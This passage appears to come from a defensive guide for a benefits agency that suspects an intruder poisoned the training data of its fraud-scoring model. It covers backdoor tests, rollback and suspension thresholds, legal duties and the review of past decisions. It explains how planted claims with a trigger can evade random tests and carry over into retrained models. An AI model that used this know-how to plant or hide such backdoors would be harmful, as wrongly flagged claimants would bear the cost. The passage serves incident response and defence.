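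The clean data should resemble model B's training data as closely as possible. If the 19 models were trained only on the March snapshot, model B might stand out because it was also trained on two months of ordinary new claims. The agency can add to the March snapshot any changes made by 31 May from accounts that the intruder could not have used. Programs that build decision trees may make no random choices, in which case all 19 models would be identical. The agency could then train each one on a different random 95% of the clean claims and compare them with models trained on 95% of the May snapshot.

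Passing the test is weak evidence that model B has no backdoor, because ordinary claims do not contain the trigger. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, retraining changed accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point on average, but accuracy on images with the patch depended heavily on how much poison they had removed. The test can also easily miss a small targeted group. If the group accounts for 50 claims in a million, a random test set of 10,000 will probably contain none of them.

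The agency could improve the test by copying the unusual entries from known false claims into ordinary ones and checking whether model B's scores change more than those of the clean models. Goel and colleagues also use known bad records when they choose settings for unlearning, giving equal weight to overall accuracy and to the share of those records that the repaired model classifies differently from before. The coalition recommends trying to reproduce the attack before a system goes back into service. But these checks help only with tampering that has already been found. If the supposedly clean data still contains 75 planted claims, the 19 comparison models may have learned the same backdoor, and model B's scores will then match theirs even when the trigger is present.

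## Deciding whether to keep, replace or withdraw the model

The invented agency knows how to replace model B, but on 20 June it does not know whether it needs to. Checking the 90,000 new or changed claims will take weeks, and all that time the model keeps choosing people to investigate. The agency can still decide quickly by answering four questions:

1. Could the intruder write to the training data, the code or the model?
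2. Is there an earlier version of the model that he could not have affected?
3. How much harm does a wrong decision do, and can the agency undo it?
4. Can staff do the work without a model?

### From the answers to an action

The agency should rule out write access only if it ran a check that would probably have revealed it. If the logs for April are missing, for example, the agency doesn't know whether the intruder had write access that month and should act as if they did.

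The harm from a wrong score depends on what staff do with it. If a high score only moves a claim up a queue, a caseworker can correct the mistake the same day. If it stops a payment, the claimant may fall behind on her rent and lose her home, and paying the arrears later will not get the home back.

| Could he write? | Clean earlier version? | Harm from a wrong decision | Can staff manage without a model? | Action |
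|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | Yes or no | Any | Yes or no | Keep the model and record the evidence |
| Yes or unknown | Yes | Any | Yes or no | Roll back while the audit runs |
| Yes or unknown | No, or doubtful | Serious or lasting | Yes | Suspend the model while the audit runs |
| Yes or unknown | No, or doubtful | Serious or lasting | No | Use scores only to order the queue, and check original evidence before acting against anyone |
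| Yes or unknown | No, or doubtful | Small and easily undone | Yes or no | Keep the model and check random cases while the audit runs |

These actions are temporary. If the audit finds tampering, the agency retrains the model on corrected data. If it can't establish what to correct, it withdraws the model. In the invented agency, the intruder could write to the claims data, but model A predates his access, so under the table the agency would roll back to model A.

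Somebody needs the authority to take a model offline at short notice. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample matrix of roles, the incident commander is accountable for this step, an engineer carries it out, and the legal team gives advice beforehand. The matrix omits the manager who runs the benefit. An agency that adopts it should add that manager, who is the person most likely to know whether staff could manage without the model.

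### Weekly costs and thresholds

Suppose a tampered model does £400,000 of harm a week through missed fraud, pointless investigations and compensation. Model A is older and misses £20,000 more in overpayments each week than a clean model B would. Working without a model costs £60,000 a week in extra staff time and missed fraud. Let *p* be the chance that somebody tampered with model B, and *q* the same chance for model A.

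| Choice | Expected weekly cost, compared with a clean model B |
|---|---|
| Keep model B | £400,000 × *p* |
| Return to model A | £20,000 + £400,000 × *q* |
| Work without a model | £60,000 |

If model A is certainly clean, returning to it costs £20,000. Keeping model B has a higher expected cost than that once *p* exceeds 20,000 / 400,000, or 5%. The agency can therefore justify rolling back even if it thinks tampering is unlikely.

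Withdrawal is better than using model A when £20,000 + £400,000 × *q* exceeds £60,000, which happens when *q* is above 10%. If the agency had no earlier model, withdrawal would be better than keeping model B when *p* exceeded 15%.

The two chances are linked, because an intruder who got in before 31 March could have affected both models. If investigators find signs of a login in February and put *p* at 30% and *q* at 12%, keeping model B would cost £120,000 a week and using model A would cost £68,000, so the agency should work without either model.

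The agency could also retrain on the May data after undoing the 14,000 changes the intruder might have made. Suppose the new model misses £5,000 more a week than a clean model B, because it lacks some late results. It would inherit any tampering in the March data, as model A does, and could also contain changes from an account that nobody has identified. The new model is cheaper than model A if the additional risk from such an account is below 3.75% (15,000 / 400,000).

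An audit can change whether the agency should use model B. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to have altered 250 claims or none, and 250 would be enough to cause the full harm. Keeping model B would then have an expected cost of £200,000 a week, so the agency would roll back at once. If an audit of 1,070 sampled claims finds no tampering, the chance of tampering falls to just under 5%, and the two models have about the same expected cost. But if the auditor suspects that the intruder altered only 25 claims, the same clean sample leaves a 43% chance of tampering, and model B should stay out of use.

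### How far to trust the thresholds

A threshold of 5% is the ratio of two estimates, so it is less exact than it looks. The harm from a tampered model is especially hard to estimate.

| Weekly harm from a tampered model | Return to A instead of keeping B | Withdraw instead of using A | Withdraw instead of keeping B |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | *p* above 20% | *q* above 40% | *p* above 60% |
| £400,000 | *p* above 5% | *q* above 10% | *p* above 15% |
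| £1,000,000 | *p* above 2% | *q* above 4% | *p* above 6% |

The probabilities are judgements too, because no agency has a long record of similar intrusions from which to calculate how often the intruder altered training data. An agency can ask several people, including someone who did not build the model, to write down their estimates separately. If the estimates range from 15% to 60%, all are above the 5% threshold and the agency can roll back without settling the disagreement. If they range from 2% to 15%, the agency should find out which piece of evidence people disagree about and check that first.

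Financial costs also leave out much of the harm a wrongful accusation does to a person. Suppose *p* is 2%, so that keeping model B costs £8,000 a week, £12,000 less than model A. If a tampered model B would also send 200 more innocent people to investigators each week, a 2% chance of tampering means an average of four more a week. The agency would then save £3,000 for each expected wrongful accusation it accepts by keeping model B. An official who would not defend that exchange in public should set the threshold for rolling back below 5%.

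Averages also don't show who is harmed. Those 200 people might all belong to one small group, whose members would then face investigation week after week. An agency can deal with this by setting a limit that applies regardless of the savings. For example, it could rule out using a model while there is unexplained evidence that someone tampered with a particular group's records.

### The case for suspending on suspicion, and the case against

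The argument for stopping early is that one mistake costs far more than the other. If the audit takes three weeks, rolling back to model A costs £60,000 if model B turns out to be clean and saves £1,140,000 if it has been tampered with. Proving that there is a backdoor could also take a very long time, during which a tampered model B would keep adding misleading labels to the next model's training data.

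Public bodies have stopped using models without waiting for proof that individuals were harmed. Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose welfare recipients for investigation, and suspended it in 2021 after outside reviewers warned that its results could be biased. Journalists later obtained the model and in 2023 published an analysis of how it treated different groups. The concerns were about the data and design the city had chosen, not tampering.

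The argument against withdrawing the model is that this can also harm claimants. People who need money for food or rent may wait longer if staff have to read every claim, and an outage can stop them from claiming on time, as when DWP took services offline in November 2026. Caseworkers also make mistakes and have prejudices, so an agency that replaces a model with their hunches may treat some groups worse than before. If an agency stops its model at every alarm, an attacker could cost it £60,000 a week by leaving signs of a break-in, without altering any claims.

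Who is harmed by withdrawing the model depends on how the agency works without it. If staff check the same number of claims as before but choose them at random, payments arrive just as quickly but more fraud gets through. DWP has reported that its advances model is about three times as effective as random selection, so a department that suspends a similar model might find only a third as much fraud. If staff check every claim, they find more fraud but everyone waits longer. A benefits agency should usually prefer random checks for a short suspension, because it can recover some overpayments later but can't undo the weeks people spent without money.

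Suspension is therefore most justified where the agency has a clean older model or a workable manual process. Without either, the agency should at least require a person to check any action the model proposes against original documents before it takes effect. It can keep model B running in the background, with its scores hidden from caseworkers, because the audit may need them for comparison.

### Data protection duties

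An agency's legal duties start before it has finished its calculations. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure of or access to it. The UK GDPR, the version the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU, has the same definition. An intruder who changes a claimant's recorded income has therefore caused a personal data breach, even without copying any data.

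The agency must report the breach to the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send details in stages. Unauthorised access alone counts as a breach, so the agency should not wait for proof that data was altered. If it learns at noon on 20 June that the intruder controlled an account with access to claims, it should report by noon on 23 June. It must also keep its own record of the breach, its effects and what staff did about it.

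Some forms of poisoning fit the legal definition of a breach poorly. An intruder who adds 40 claims by people who do not exist has not altered any real person's data, and neither has one who edits only the training code. The Coalition for Secure AI counts attacks on a model's integrity as breaches, but the legal definition is narrower. However, most intruders who could add such claims or edit the code would also have had unauthorised access to personal data.

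The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the 2026 amendments to the AI Act came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An agency should therefore check the current text before relying on the 72-hour rule.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply only to high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists access to essential services as a high-risk field, which would probably include a model that scores benefit claims. The Act sets separate duties for providers and for deployers, who use a system. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious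 AI Incidents*. The invented agency trains and uses model B, so it would have both sets of duties.

A provider's training data must be relevant, representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires security measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, where appropriate. If a provider has reason to think that a system breaks the Act's rules, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

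The deployer's duty is the most relevant to this decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version published before the 2026 amendments, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk, and must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. The article doesn't specify how probable the risk must be. Evidence that an intruder controlled an account with write access might well be reason enough, even if an agency put the chance of tampering at 3% and its own costs favoured keeping the model. It is less clear whether returning to model A counts as suspending the system or as continuing to use an older version of it, so the agency should ask the authority.

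Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. For the hypothetical agency, those logs would include model B's scores, but perhaps not the claims database's record of who edited each claim. An agency could therefore comply and still lose the logs that are most important for the audit.

According to Latham & Watkins, the term "serious incident" covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, so it could include a tampered model that discriminates against a group. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents* says the provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or that there is a reasonable likelihood of this, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

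An agency that bought its model has to make the report itself if it cannot reach the supplier. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, this includes cases where the supplier does not answer within 24 hours. The 24-hour limit comes from draft guidance that the European Commission put out for comment (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

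Most of these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Start date for a benefits model |
|---|---|
| Data quality and protection against poisoning | 2 December 2027 |
| Corrective action by providers | 2 December 2027 |
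| Suspension and log-keeping by deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| Reports of serious incidents | 2 August 2026 on paper, but in doubt until December 2027 |
| Compliance for public-sector systems already in use | 2 August 2030, or earlier after a significant design change |

*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists 2 August 2026 as the date the incident-reporting duty starts, but the rules that classify a benefits model as high-risk start 16 months later. Until then, it is hard to see which benefits models the duty could cover, though an agency can report incidents voluntarily.

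As the last row of the table shows, a model in service before 2 December 2027 has until August 2030 to comply, unless its design changes significantly after the December date. Retraining the same kind of model on corrected claims might not count as such a change, but replacing it with a different kind probably would. This gives agencies an incentive to keep the existing design, but they should not keep a weaker one after an intrusion just to preserve the later deadline.

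To find out whether an intruder targeted an ethnic group or disabled people, an agency may need data that privacy law protects especially strictly. The European Union's amendments also added an article that allows providers and deployers to use such data to detect and correct bias, if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They have to restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

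### United States and United Kingdom

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's rules on federal use of AI with memorandum M-25-21 in 2025. Under the current rules, an AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. A system stays in this category even if a human reviews its output.

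Since April 2026, federal agencies have had to follow minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI. These include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight, and timely human review with a chance to appeal. An agency that does not comply must safely stop using the AI. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and must report the waiver within 30 days.

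Agencies must monitor a model for harm to its security as well as its performance, and act on what they find. The minimum practices do not require them to suspend a model because of an intrusion. The rules bind only federal agencies, whereas states largely run many US benefits, including unemployment insurance.

The United Kingdom has no general AI law that requires departments to suspend a suspect model. Departments must follow data protection law, the Equality Act and ordinary administrative law, which requires decisions to have a rational basis in relevant facts. The public sector equality duty requires them to consider how their policies, including a policy of keeping a suspect model, affect protected groups. When a significant decision is fully automated, the people affected have rights to information, to make their case and to have a person intervene. These automated-decision rules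 may not apply to an agency whose caseworkers review every flagged claim, provided the review is more than a formality.

Central departments also publish transparency records for their models, such as DWP's record for the advances model. A department that withdraws a model should update its record so that the public isn't reading about safeguards for a system no longer in use.

### Reviewing decisions already made

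Taking model B out of service does not help the people whose claims it has already sent to investigators. Suppose it scored 10,000 claims a week for three weeks and flagged 5% of them, or 1,500 claims. The agency can score all 30,000 again with model A within minutes. If model A also flags 1,500, and 1,200 claims are on both lists, the 600 claims that only one model flagged need attention.

| Model B | Model A | Claims | What may have gone wrong |
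|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Not flagged | 300 | An unwarranted investigation |
| Not flagged | Flagged | 300 | A fraudulent claim that got through |
| Flagged | Flagged | 1,200 | Probably nothing that this intruder caused through the model |

At ten minutes each, staff can review the 600 cases on which the models disagree in 100 hours. They should start with people whose payments have stopped, then those repaying money, and then those under investigation who still receive their benefit. Most of the disagreements will probably have innocent explanations, because model B also learned from two months of newer claims. If model A may also have been tampered with, agreement between the models proves little, and staff should also review a random sample of the other 29,400 cases.

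A refusal that began with a flag from a tampered model may still stand if an investigator found real evidence of fraud. But the intruder may have altered that evidence too, so the reviewer needs the original documents. The agency also has to review payments based on altered entries that model B never scored, because a false rent figure by itself changes the amount a claimant receives.

Michigan's experience shows the harm of reviewing decisions too late. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, often with no human review. When the agency later re-examined about 22,000 of the fully automated findings, it overturned 93% of them. By then the state had seized tax refunds and part of some people's wages, and it didn't agree to a $20 million settlement until 2022. MiDAS used fixed rules rather than learning from data, and its errors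 came from its design, not from tampering. But after an attack, an agency would likewise have to find everyone affected and decide their cases again.

The agency should reopen cases itself instead of waiting for appeals, since people often miss the deadline or assume that the decision was right. Its legal powers may not clearly cover errors caused by an intrusion. In UK benefits law, DWP can revise a decision at any time because of official error, but the definition excludes errors that someone outside the department caused or materially contributed to. Read literally, that could exclude an error caused by an intruder. A department should settle early which power it will use, so that nobody loses money because the error came from an intruder rather than an official.

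### Telling the people affected

If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the GDPR and the UK GDPR require the agency to tell them without undue delay and in plain language. The notice has to describe the breach, its likely consequences and the agency's response, and include a contact.

This duty may miss many of the people whom a tampered model harms. A claimant can face an investigation because of false records about other people, even if every entry in her own file is correct. Her own data may not have been breached, so the law may not entitle her to a notice. The AI Act will require deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, but that does not tell them that the system went wrong. The agency should still write to everyone in the "flagged by B only" row, say that its model may have been at fault, and offer a review by someone who has not seen the score.

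The agency can also use a letter to audit the claims of the 90,000 people whose claims are new or changed, by listing the rent, address and income in each person's file and asking whether they are right. At £1 a letter this costs £90,000, while checking every claim by hand would take 15,000 hours. An impostor will confirm his own false claim. Many honest people will not reply, so the agency should never hold silence against anyone. It should also send the letter to an address it held before 3 April, in case the intruder changed the current one.

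If the agency writes to people in June, it can say only that their records may have changed, and it may frighten tens of thousands of them for nothing. If it waits until September, some of them will have lost three months in which to correct a mistake. Where the law does not set the date, a reasonable compromise is to write early to people whose payments have stopped and later to the rest.

### Conditions for return to service

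Before the audit ends, the agency should write down the conditions for bringing a model back, because pressure to restore the service grows every week. The cost formula alone would set a weak standard. Under the formula, a retrained model that misses no extra overpayments is worth using instead of model A if its chance of tampering is below 5%, but the limit rises to 15% if the alternative is working without a model. An agency with no good alternative would accept three times as much risk to claimants simply because its staff were overworked.

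A fixed list avoids this. Before a model scores live claims again, the agency should require that:

- investigators have confirmed that the intruder is out and have closed the exposure window;
- staff have corrected or left out every suspect change, including unexplained deletions;
- somebody outside the project has compared the training code with the approved version;
- the model has passed tests on small groups and on copies of the known false claims;
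- the agency has a clean older model, or a manual process, to which it can return within a day;
- a named official has signed to accept the remaining risk.

Under the US rules for high-impact AI, a reviewer inside the agency who took no part in development examines the impact assessment, and the person who accepts the risk has to sign it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say that owners need to verify and validate a model each time they introduce new data, so they should run the tests again at the next scheduled retraining.

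A staged return limits the damage if the tests missed something. The agency could use the new model for 1,000 claims a week, a tenth of the total, and use model A for the rest. Suppose a group makes up 2% of claims and the new model normally flags 5% of the group's innocent members. Over two weeks, the agency would expect about two wrongful flags among about 40 claims from the group. If tampering had raised the rate to 25%, it would expect about ten, which would be enough to stop the trial.

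Very small groups need a different test. If a group accounts for 50 claims in a million, a trial of 1,000 claims a week would include one claim from the group about every 20 weeks. Before the trial starts, the agency should check the labels on the group's past claims, run those claims through the new model, and compare the scores with model A's.

During the trial, the agency should keep checking a random control group of claims in the same way as the claims the model picks. It should decide in advance what would end the trial, such as eight wrongful flags among those 40 claims, and give the duty manager authority to switch back to model A without calling a meeting.
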